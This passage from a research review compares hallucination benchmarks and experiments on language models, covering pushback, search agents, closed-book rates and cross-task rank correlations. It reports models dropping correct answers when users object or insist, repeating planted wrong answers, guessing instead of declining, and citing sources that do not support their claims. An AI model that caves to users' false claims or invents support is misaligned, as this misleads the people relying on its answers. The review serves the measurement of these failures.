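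| OLMo 2 7B, ARC | Long | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | 74% | −1.2 |

When the model had room to reply, the challenge seemed to lower accuracy only for OLMo 2 on ARC. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 2.4, so the true effect could be zero or slightly positive.

A longer reply limit mainly helped the models correct mistakes. On ARC, Qwen3 corrected more than twice as many wrong answers with the long limit as with the short one, and abandoned the same share of right answers. Tests that require short replies may therefore make pushback look more harmful than it is. *SycEval*, for example, requested a "CONCISE response" in its rebuttals. Lee also told Qwen3 4B to keep its answer unless it had a reason to switch, but this made no clear difference when replies were short.

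An apology is also a poor sign of whether the model has changed its answer. OLMo 2 opened 80% of its long MMLU replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers.

### Corrections that contain the answer

Multiple-choice questions make self-correction easier because the right answer is always one of the options. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) instead used trivia questions with short free-form answers and varied the user's follow-up message. Qwen2.5 7B answered 119 of 200 questions correctly at first, and these were its results after one follow-up:

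| Follow-up message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| Says it is wrong and gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Says it is wrong and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |
| States a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |

Accuracy fell by almost 30 points when the user expressed doubt without naming an answer. In Lee's terms, the model corrected 15% of its wrong answers and dropped 60% of its right ones, which gives a break-even accuracy of only 20%. The short answers and the type of question probably both contributed. If a model doesn't know who wrote a song, thinking for longer is unlikely to help. (Most of the 15 losses in the third row are scoring errors, in which the first answer was already correct in a different form.)

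When a wrong answer survived one request to try again, asking again rarely fixed it. Three more requests fixed two of the 81 wrong answers, and asking the original question in a new chat fixed none. When offered a chance to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had been getting right. Stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing.

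A user who already knows the correct answer has little need of the tool, so Tran also tested whether evidence could correct the models' errors. For each question, Tran used a keyword search to pick one sentence from related documents and added it to the conversation. This corrected 22% to 27% of the persistent errors in four models. The sentence contained the answer in only about a quarter of cases. The models recovered on 90 of the 111 questions where it did, compared with 20 of the 330 where it didn't. Sentences without the answer could also turn up to 70% of correct answers into wrong ones.

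Pasting in a passage is therefore useful if it settles the question, but risky if it is merely on the same topic. Another option is to show the model both answers without saying which came first. Unlike repeating the question in a new chat, this lets the model compare the two. Kim and Khashabi, in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorse a user's counterargument more readily when it arrives as a follow-up than when they evaluate both sides together.

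### Wrong answers in the hands of search agents

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) studied whether evidence can overcome a wrong answer already in the conversation. The researchers used hard questions that come with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each model first answered from memory, and the researchers kept the questions it got wrong. They then put its wrong answer into a new conversation, either as something the assistant had said or as something the user believed.

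In one part of the study, the models could not search but received passages that contained the correct answer. This table shows how much their accuracy changed when the conversation also included a wrong answer, compared with when they received the same passages without one.

| Model | Assistant had stated the wrong answer confidently | User insisted on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |
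| Gemma 4 | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |
| Nemotron 3 | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |

Three of the four models were almost unaffected by their own earlier mistake once they had the evidence. The exception was Nemotron, which repeated the wrong answer in 49.1% of its responses when the user was insistent.

The insistent user affected gpt-oss differently. Of the 67 correct answers it changed, 34 became abstentions and only 19 became the user's answer. A test that counted only agreement with the user would have missed the other 48. But the user's message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so some abstentions may have been refusals to do so.

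The earlier mistake had much more influence when models had no evidence that contained the answer. When the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer, and the assistant had stated its mistake confidently, models repeated the mistake in 82% of the answers they committed to.

In the other part of the study, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron could search the collection and open pages. Here the wrong answer was only a hedged guess, such as "My best guess without searching is" followed by the answer. On 100 questions, this guess raised the share of final answers that repeated the mistake from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy fell from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 but rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron, perhaps because some of Nemotron's new answers replaced other wrong ones or failures to answer.

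Searching more widely did little to fix the mistakes. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the agents found more of the pages that contained the answer, but accuracy rose by only half a point (95% confidence interval −5 to 6). In a smaller test on about 25 questions, the researchers put the right page at the top of the first results, but in more than half of the runs the agents still didn't open a page that settled the question.

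Giving the agent the decisive passage directly worked much better. It raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with giving them a passage that did not settle the question. Even then, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 runs, and returned no answer. A user who wants to correct a research tool may therefore do better to quote the relevant passage than to tell it to search again, although two models and about 25 questions are limited evidence for general advice.

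### Citations after pushback

Among these experiments, only the one by Pagadala and colleagues let models search, and they searched a fixed collection instead of the open web. The wrong guess came before the search, and the insistent user appeared only in the part without search, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user objects after a tool has searched and cited its sources. Tran supplied retrieved sentences, so the models did not search for them. The studies of puzzles, invented papers and reply length tested models without search, and *SycEval* does not report any use of search.

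These experiments measured whether the answer changed after pushback, but none of them counted fabricated or unsupported citations before and after. An objection might lead a tool to reopen a page and detect that it does not support the claim, but it might also lead the tool to look for sources that agree with the user, or to invent one. Naboulsi found that requests for citations raised fabrication in models answering from memory, so it is worth testing whether objections also lead tools to invent sources.

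Under Lee's formula, such a test would need to measure how often the tool repairs bad citations and how often it spoils good ones. Suppose 8% of a tool's citations are bad and a user disputes every citation. The tool has 11.5 good citations for each bad one, so to reduce the number of bad citations, it must repair them at more than 11.5 times the rate at which it spoils good ones. If it replaced 5% of its good citations with bad ones, it would have to repair more than 57.5% of the bad ones. A link checker avoids most of this risk because it identifies which addresses failed, whereas a user who asks "Are you sure?" about everything gives the model no clue which citations are bad.

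## Answering from memory compared with answering from search

Most of the pushback experiments tested models without search, and so does AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025. By the test's definition, Claude Mythos 5 has a hallucination rate of about 79% and Claude Sonnet 5 about 50%, even though Mythos gives fewer wrong answers. Google's FACTS suite tests models both from memory and with search, and its results suggest that a closed-book rate is only a rough guide to how a research tool will behave.

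### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were too easy or ambiguous. Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. An LLM judge marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong. If the model replies that it would have to look the figure up, the judge marks the question as not attempted.

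The models have no tools, and their instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it does not reward blind guessing as ordinary grading does. The hallucination rate is a separate figure:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partially correct answers + abstentions)

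The formula excludes correct answers. A model that gets 95 out of 100 questions right and the other five wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that declines all 100 has a rate of 0%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses the same test but reports wrong answers as a share of all questions. Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of the questions correctly, answered 26.5% wrongly, and declined the other 26.6%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 26.5% by Anthropic's definition and about 50% by the Artificial Analysis formula, 26.5 ÷ (26.5 + 26.6).

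This table applies both definitions to four Claude models. It also shows wrong answers as a share of the answers each model gave. The figures without a decimal are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 16% | 35.0% | 42% | 69% |
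| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 26.5% | 36% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 21% | 21.2% | 27% | 51% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 73% | 5.7% | 20.9% | 22% | 79% |

Mythos 5 is the best of the four by the first two measures of error and the worst by the last. It knows far more than the others, so it has fewer chances to guess, but it takes most of them. (Anthropic graded answers only as correct, incorrect or uncertain, with no category for partially correct ones, so Artificial Analysis might get slightly different rates from the same answers.)

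A low hallucination rate can mislead in the same way. In the first results from November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%. Haiku declined to answer much more often, but when the models did answer, they were wrong about equally often. Ignoring partially correct answers, about 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong.

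The Artificial Analysis formula has the advantage that easy questions hardly affect it. Suppose Sonnet 5 answered 1,000 questions, and the testers then removed 200 that it had got right. Its wrong answers would rise from 26.5% to 33% of all questions, but its rate by the formula would stay at 50%, because the denominator excludes questions answered correctly. The formula is therefore a more consistent measure of a model's tendency to guess than a rate per question.

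The rate does not completely isolate that tendency. It is calculated on the questions each model missed, so a model that answers more questions correctly is judged on a smaller and probably harder set. Models also give some wrong answers with high confidence, which leaves them no basis for abstaining. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of models by reliability may not hold in other situations or for question sets of a different difficulty.

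### Rates for the models of late 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026 with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. These are its recent rates by effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% |
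| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The rates for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort come from the firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon. The two 4% rates come from its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figure for Fable 5.2 is calculated from that page, which lists 79% correct answers and a net score of 67 for the model. It must therefore have answered about 12% of questions wrongly, out of the 21% it did not get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

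Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also the two most accurate models on the test. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% means that it answered fewer than 4% of all questions wrongly, far below the figure of about 12% for Fable 5.2. But Argon must also have declined, or only partially answered, about a third of the questions. The three best net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, so Argon's is at most 64. Since it gave so few wrong answers, it must have got no more than about 66% of the questions right.

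Small models can also have very low rates. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the old question set was 1%, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reported for MiniCPM5-1B. That model has about a billion parameters, and the frontier models have hundreds of times as many. A model this small probably knows few of the answers and declines to answer nearly all the questions.

Accuracy has improved quickly. The best model answered 39% of the questions correctly in the paper's first results and 57% in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. On the harder question set, the best score rose from 67% in September to 79% in December. Rates of guessing have changed less steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, but the rate rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Removing easy questions should not change this rate much, so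 the rise may be real. Anthropic similarly found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

Reported hallucination rates for the same model can differ greatly. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis gave the same model 51%. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis almost certainly used different questions and denominators to get results this far apart, so neither figure disproves the other.

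### The same models with and without search

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on four kinds of task. It comes from Google, which makes Gemini.

The memory test has 2,104 closed-book questions about facts that people look up and that Wikipedia contains, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The search test has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps to answer. One example is how many solo albums the owner of 2017's most followed Instagram account had released before reaching that position. Every model used the same search engine, Brave, so differences in the scores reflect how well the models searched and read.

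In the document test, a model writes a long answer using only a supplied text. The answer fails if any claim lacks support in the text, or if it is too vague to meet the request. In the image test, a model answers questions about pictures and charts, and its answer must include the essential facts without contradicting any others.

This table gives the percentage of answers that passed each test for eight of the models.

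| Model | Memory | Search | Document | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 54.7% | 25.7% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 41.5% |

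These were the first results, from December 2025, and newer models have since replaced all eight.

The 15 models' scores varied much less with search, where they ranged from 60% to 84%, than from memory, where they ranged from 16% to 76%. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 46 points from memory but by only 11 with search. A model can therefore score poorly from memory and still do well with search.

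The two tests use different questions, so the gap between a model's two scores does not measure the benefit of turning search on. The researchers also selected each set for difficulty, keeping a memory question only if five open models had all failed it and a search question only if Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed it without searching. For some search questions, a Gemini model that could search also had to fail. This probably lowered the search scores of Google's models, especially the older ones.

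In one comparison, the researchers tested earlier Gemini models on the same questions with search off and on. They used the largest group of search questions, which take two steps to answer. Accuracy rose only from 30% without search to 38% with it. This result covers one kind of question and models that are now old, but it suggests that search may not account for all of Opus 4.5's 43-point gap.

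FACTS also averages the four scores into one, which hides differences that are important for a research tool. OpenAI's o3 averaged 52.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 51.3%. But o3 was far better at answering from memory, while Opus was far better at staying within a supplied document, which matters more for a tool that reads sources and reports what they contain.

The document scores are less certain than the others. Two LLM judges graded the answers, and on a sample of 320 they agreed with human raters 76% and 72% of the time. The human raters had passed about 79% of those answers, so a judge that passed every answer would have agreed with them more often. The researchers chose these judges because they were better at catching unsupported answers, but small differences between models on this test still mean little. Vectara, a company that sells search software, measures a similar skill on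 its own leaderboard, which reports how often models add unsupported information when they summarise a document.

### Do models that guess from memory also guess after a search?

A closed-book rate should be most useful for predicting what a tool does when its search fails. If the right page is missing, the model is in much the same position as in a closed-book test, since it must either guess or report that it found nothing. Cheng and colleagues report how often each model declined to answer, so the Artificial Analysis formula can be applied to both of their tests.

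| Model | Wrong from memory | Rate from memory | Wrong with search | Rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.2% | 94% | 11.8% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.3% | 93% | 18.5% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 33.6% | 81% | 19.3% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.5% | 80% | 9.9% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 31.0% | 70% | 13.2% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.4% | 20% | 9.6% | 30% |

The "wrong" columns are shares of all questions, and the "rate" columns are shares of the questions the model did not get right. The memory figures include a few answers the judge could not classify.

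Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 guessed about equally often when answering from memory. When they could search but didn't get the right answer, Grok gave a wrong answer rather than declining 78% of the time, and Opus did so 37% of the time. Opus may have declined when its search found nothing useful, while Grok answered anyway. The memory and search tests used different questions, which could explain part of the change. But both models answered the same two sets, so the questions can't easily explain why one model changed so much more than the other.

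Declining to answer some questions also made Opus more reliable than its accuracy suggests. With search, it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% for Gemini 3 Pro, but about 12% of the answers each model gave were wrong.

### What a buyer can learn from a closed-book rate

How much guessing matters depends on how often the search fails and how well the model reads what it finds. Suppose a tool receives 1,000 questions and finds a page with the answer for 900. The model knows 40 of the other 100 answers from memory, which leaves 60 questions on which it must guess or decline. If it guesses at GPT-6.2 Astra's closed-book rate of 59%, it will give about 35 wrong answers, compared with about two at Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4%.

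If the model also misreads one page in ten, it will make 90 more errors, for a total of 125 with the first rate and 92 with the second, so the large difference in guessing has a fairly small effect. If it misreads only one page in a hundred, the totals are 44 and 11, and guessing accounts for most of the difference between a good tool and a bad one. The closed-book rate does not show which case applies, because the test contains no pages to misread. The test also contains no citations, so it cannot measure unsupported ones.

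The example also assumes that a failed search returns nothing. More often, it returns something close, such as a trial in adults when the question was about teenagers. A model that would have declined to answer from memory may then answer from that result. Closed-book tests don't measure this effect.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems with search tools, because a model that recognises gaps in its knowledge should also be better at deciding when to search. This is plausible, since some chatbots have given wrong answers about recent news without searching, but the paper does not test it. They also point out that a model needs some knowledge to search well. For example, it may have to recognise an acronym before it can write a useful query.

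A buyer who uses these rates should check that they match the product's model and setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, and a vendor may use either. The vendor's instructions also matter, because models tested on AA-Omniscience are explicitly told to admit ignorance and those in a commercial product may not be. The model with the best net score also varied by subject in the first results, with Claude Opus 4.1 leading in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

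A more direct test is to ask the tool some questions whose answers are in its collection and some whose answers are not, and count how often it declines each kind. This measures how often the product itself guesses after a failed search, and whether it declines questions it could have answered.

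## Whether a rate on one task predicts the rate on another

A buyer can rarely find a published rate for the exact task they need. A law firm may know only how often a model misreports medical guidelines, or a publisher may know only how often an agent's links fail. A rate from a different task could still help in three ways. A model's rate might be roughly the same on both tasks. The rates might differ while the order of the models stays the same, which is enough for choosing between them. Or one kind of error, such as dead links, might predict another, such as unsupported claims.

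On the available evidence, a model's hallucination rate on one task is not a reliable estimate of its rate on another. The ranking of models often stays similar across tasks when one team tests them all in the same way, but it is less stable among the best models, and turning on search can reverse it. Whether a cited link works is almost no guide to whether the page supports the claim.

### The same models in four fields

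The most useful data come from *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation opens with a prepared question, then a language model plays the user and writes two follow-ups. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools.

The tested model is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims. In law, research and medicine, an LLM judge checks up to five claims per reply, reading the full text of the sources where it can. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source does not support it. In programming, it counts a whole reply as hallucinated if the code uses a package or function that does not exist.

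This table gives the rates for nine of the 17 configurations, meaning models with particular settings. Newer models have since replaced them.

| Configuration | Law | Research | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |
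| GLM-4.7-thinking | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% |
| Kimi K2-thinking | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

### Levels depend mostly on the task

GPT-5.2-thinking made unsupported claims about law a third of the time and about research three quarters of the time. Across the 15 configurations without search, the average rate was 88% in both research and medicine, 55% in law and 50% in code.

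A buyer cannot estimate a model's research rate by adding a fixed amount to its law rate, because the gap between the two ranged from 20 points for GPT-5 nano to 42 for GPT-5.2-thinking. Four configurations had similar law rates, from 44.8% to 46.9%, but their research rates ranged from 79% to 87% and their code rates from 26% to 41%.

Differences between fields account for 74% of the variation in the 60 rates without search, and differences between models account for 19%. The other 7% comes from models doing unusually well or badly in a particular field. The type of question also mattered more than the model in the experiments on pushback.

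Some of this comes from differences in units. GPT-5.2-thinking has almost the same rate in law and code, but the law figure is the share of claims that are hallucinated, while the code figure is the share of replies that contain a hallucination. If each legal claim independently had a 33.5% chance of being hallucinated, a reply with five claims would have an 87% chance of containing at least one hallucination. Leaving out code hardly changes the result, though, since the field still accounts for 78% of the variation.

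The difference between benchmarks can be even larger. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5 models hallucinated about 1% of the time on LongFact, a test of long answers, even without browsing. In *HALLUHARD*, the standard GPT-5 averaged 72% without its thinking mode and 65% with it. LongFact covers subjects that the web documents extensively, whereas half the research questions in *HALLUHARD* come from papers with only five to 30 citations.

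How obscure the facts are may matter more than the field. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and papers and about invented ones. The models usually declined to answer questions about the invented works but often guessed about the obscure ones, and the field made no clear difference. Training data probably contains traces of an obscure paper, which may be enough to make a model guess. A firm that asks about famous cases could therefore see much lower hallucination rates than one that asks about obscure regulations, even though both do legal research.

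Hallucination rates also vary across tasks when the model is given the documents. RAGTruth is a collection of model answers that had to rely on supplied material, with hallucinations marked by human annotators. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that, on RAGTruth's three tasks, GPT-4, by now a very old model, hallucinated in 28% of its descriptions of businesses from structured data, 8% of its news summaries and 4% of its answers to everyday questions.

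Dubanowska and colleagues nearly matched a leading hallucination detector by using only the type of task, without reading the answers. Their rule labelled every business description as hallucinated and everything else as sound. With answers from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, the rule ranked a hallucinated answer above a sound one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The detector, which analyses the model's internal activity, scored 73% to 75%, and guessing would score 50%. Much of what the detector picked up was probably the type of task. Most detectors the researchers tested did little better than chance on data they had not been trained or tuned on.

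Whether the hallucination rate rises or falls during a conversation also depends on the task. In *HALLUHARD*, rates rose in later turns on the tasks that required citations, partly because models repeated earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In coding, rates fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to users moving from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

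### The order of models is more stable

The 15 configurations without search came in a similar order in every field. These are the rank correlations, calculated from the published rates.

| | Research | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Research | | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Medicine | | | 0.72 |

The correlation between law and research is based on each configuration's rank in the two fields, counting from the lowest rate. GPT-5 ranks 8th in law and 11th in research, a difference of 3, which squared is 9. GLM-4.7 ranks 13th in law and 10th in research, which also gives 9. The squared differences for all 15 configurations add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 30 ÷ (15 × 224), or 0.95.

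Two DeepSeek configurations account for much of the disagreement between hallucination rates in medicine and in code. One of them, DeepSeek Reasoner, has the 7th-lowest rate in medicine and the highest in code. Excluding both raises the correlation between the two tasks from 0.72 to 0.87. For most of the other models, the rate in medicine roughly predicts the rate in code.

These correlations also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because models from one developer share training data and methods. Six of the 15 configurations are versions of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 nano predictably does worse than GPT-5 in every field. Ranking only the strongest configuration from each of the six developers gives the same order in law, research and medicine. A random order would match another exactly one time in 720, so this is good evidence that the rates in those fields are related. That order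 has a correlation of 0.66 with the order in code, which a random order would match or exceed about one time in 11.

Large differences between strong and weak models also inflate the correlations, but few buyers are choosing between GPT-5.2-thinking and GPT-5 nano. The five configurations with the lowest average rates are three from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All three OpenAI configurations did better than the other two in medicine and worse in code, although Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2-thinking in code was only half a point. The rank correlation between medicine and code for these five is −0.6. Five configurations are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show that a high correlation across a whole leaderboard may be little help in choosing among the top models.

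### Search can reverse the order

Fan and colleagues tested only two models with search, GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5, and the model with the lower hallucination rate changed in all four fields when search was added. Without search, GPT's rate was lower in law, research and medicine, and Opus's was lower in code. With search, the gap in law was under three points and could be chance, but Opus's rate was 23 points lower than GPT's in research and 13 points higher in code.

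Search therefore changed which model had the lower rate and how much the rates varied by field. With search, Opus's rates were all between 29% and 33%, while GPT's ranged from 16% to 53%. Someone who had tested the models only on code would have picked GPT for research, where its rate was almost twice Opus's.

The sources each model found may explain the result in research. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. GPT may therefore have cited papers based on their titles and abstracts and got the details wrong. If so, the same two models could rank differently in a tool that can read PDFs. Google's FACTS tests are another reason for caution, since Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by much more when answering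 from memory than when using search.

### Other tests of whether results transfer

Few researchers have studied transfer between tasks directly, but some have measured it to check a new benchmark. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.74 between how accurately 14 models described subjects from the Chinese Wikipedia and how well they located errors that the researchers had planted in other texts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that both tasks draw on the same stored knowledge, which would explain the correlation.

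They also compared planted errors with ones that models had made naturally. For English text, models ranked in nearly the same order by accuracy on both kinds (a correlation of 0.93). For records of agents using tools, the correlation was only 0.44, which was not statistically significant. A benchmark built from planted errors may therefore predict accuracy on natural errors for text but not for agents. The agent test is arguably closer to a research tool's work, because a grader has to compare each step with what the agent's tools returned instead of relying on general knowledge.

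*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares an existing leaderboard with a new test of the same general ability. The two hallucination rankings put the same model ahead in 77.9% of the 190 possible pairs, compared with about 50% for a random order. In *HALLUHARD*, the rankings for law and research matched on 91% of pairs, and those for medicine and code on 75%. So changing the benchmark while keeping the subject broadly the same altered the order about as much as moving from medicine to code. One part of the leaderboard, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, was only weakly related to the new test.

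RAGTruth provides another check, using models that answer from supplied documents. For its six original models, the rank correlations between the three tasks are all about 0.8. Two of the six are GPT models that did far better than the other four on all three tasks, so the agreement again comes partly from a large gap between two groups of models.

Comparing models across separate studies is harder, because the search set-up changes along with the task. Six models appear in both *HALLUHARD* and Onweller and colleagues' study of research reports. Without search, Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest average hallucination rate of the six in *HALLUHARD*. In the study of reports, where every model could search, its citations have the second-highest rate of support. The rank correlation between the two studies across all six models is only 0.3. But Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models tested with search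 in both studies, rank in the same order, with Opus 4.5 supporting its claims better. This fits the idea that results with search predict performance on other search tasks better than results from memory do, though two models are far too few to confirm it.

### Whether one kind of error predicts another

Dead links are much easier to detect than unsupported claims, but the results from Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model's rate of one doesn't predict its rate of the other. For the 11 leading models in their study, the rank correlation between the share of working links and the share of supported claims is −0.03. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini had the two highest shares of working links but ranked 9th and last for support.

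With only 11 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. Every model's links also worked at least 94% of the time, so the models differed little on this measure. A tool whose links fail half the time may well have other problems. Including the study's three weaker open models raises the correlation to 0.31.

Relevance is a better predictor of support. The correlation between a model's share of on-topic pages and its share of supported claims is 0.55, and a random ordering of the models would produce a correlation that high only about one time in 20. But part of this relationship is automatic, because a page on the wrong subject can't support the claim. Dividing each model's support rate by its relevance rate removes that part, giving an estimate of the share of on-topic pages that support their claims. This share has a correlation of only about 0.3 with relevance,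 so choosing relevant pages and reporting them accurately seem to be largely separate abilities.

Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately for research questions. A claim that fails in both ways is counted in both columns.

| Configuration | Wrong or missing reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
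| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, the two models had almost the same rate of bad references, but GPT's rate of unsupported content was 22 percentage points higher than Opus's. Someone who checked only whether the references were real would have rated the models equal. Search cut bad references by more than three quarters for both models, but it cut unsupported content by 30% for GPT and 65% for Opus, so the improvement in one kind of error does not predict the improvement in the other.

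### One model with rates from 1% to 87%

Several teams have tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) also reports a result for it, from a test in which models explored databases of company reports, behavioural data and hospital records. The paper defines a hallucination as a true statement that the model could not have derived from the data it had seen.

| Who tested it | What counts as a failure | Rate |
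|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Link in a report does not work | 1.1% |
| *Hunt Instead of Wait* | True statement not derived from the data | 1.1% to 6.2% |
| Rao and colleagues | Web address does not resolve | 9.4% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Reference written from memory is fabricated | 13% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited page does not support the sentence | 48.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Research claim from memory has a bad reference or unsupported content | 87.3% |

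Most of these rates measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to match. But both teams that counted dead links tried to measure nearly the same failure, and one rate is still more than eight times the other.

Differences between the questions probably explain only a small part of the gap. Sonnet's lowest rate in the study by Rao and colleagues was in mathematics, where 4.0% of the addresses did not resolve, still well above 1.1%.

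The harness, meaning the software and instructions around the model, probably matters more. Rao and colleagues counted the addresses in the search tool's records, whereas Onweller and colleagues counted links in finished reports. A model that checks pages and leaves dead links out of its report would lower the rate only in Onweller and colleagues' study.

The teams also used different checkers. Onweller and colleagues used a program that can load pages built with JavaScript, and they retried failed requests up to five times. Rao and colleagues' checker sent simpler requests and counted timeouts as failures. These differences should make Onweller and colleagues' failure rates lower, but they also count blocked pages as failures, which Rao and colleagues do not, and that should make their rates higher. Blocked pages made up 7% to 17% of the addresses in Rao and colleagues' study, depending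 on the model. Sonnet's rate in Onweller and colleagues' study was only 1.1%, so their program must have got past most such blocks, or the reports must have cited few pages that had them.

Rao and colleagues measured the rate of dead links twice for the same three models, and Sonnet went from the worst of the three to the best. The second measurement, for the experiment with their link checker, covered a fifth of the questions and came before any repairs. Sonnet's rate fell from 9.4% to 4.9%, while GPT-5.1's rose from 8.5% to 16.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4.2% to 6.1%. The link checker treats timeouts as unknown instead of dead, which could explain Sonnet's fall but not the other models' rises. The rises probably reflect changes in which addresses the researchers counted, or differences between the subset and the full set of questions.

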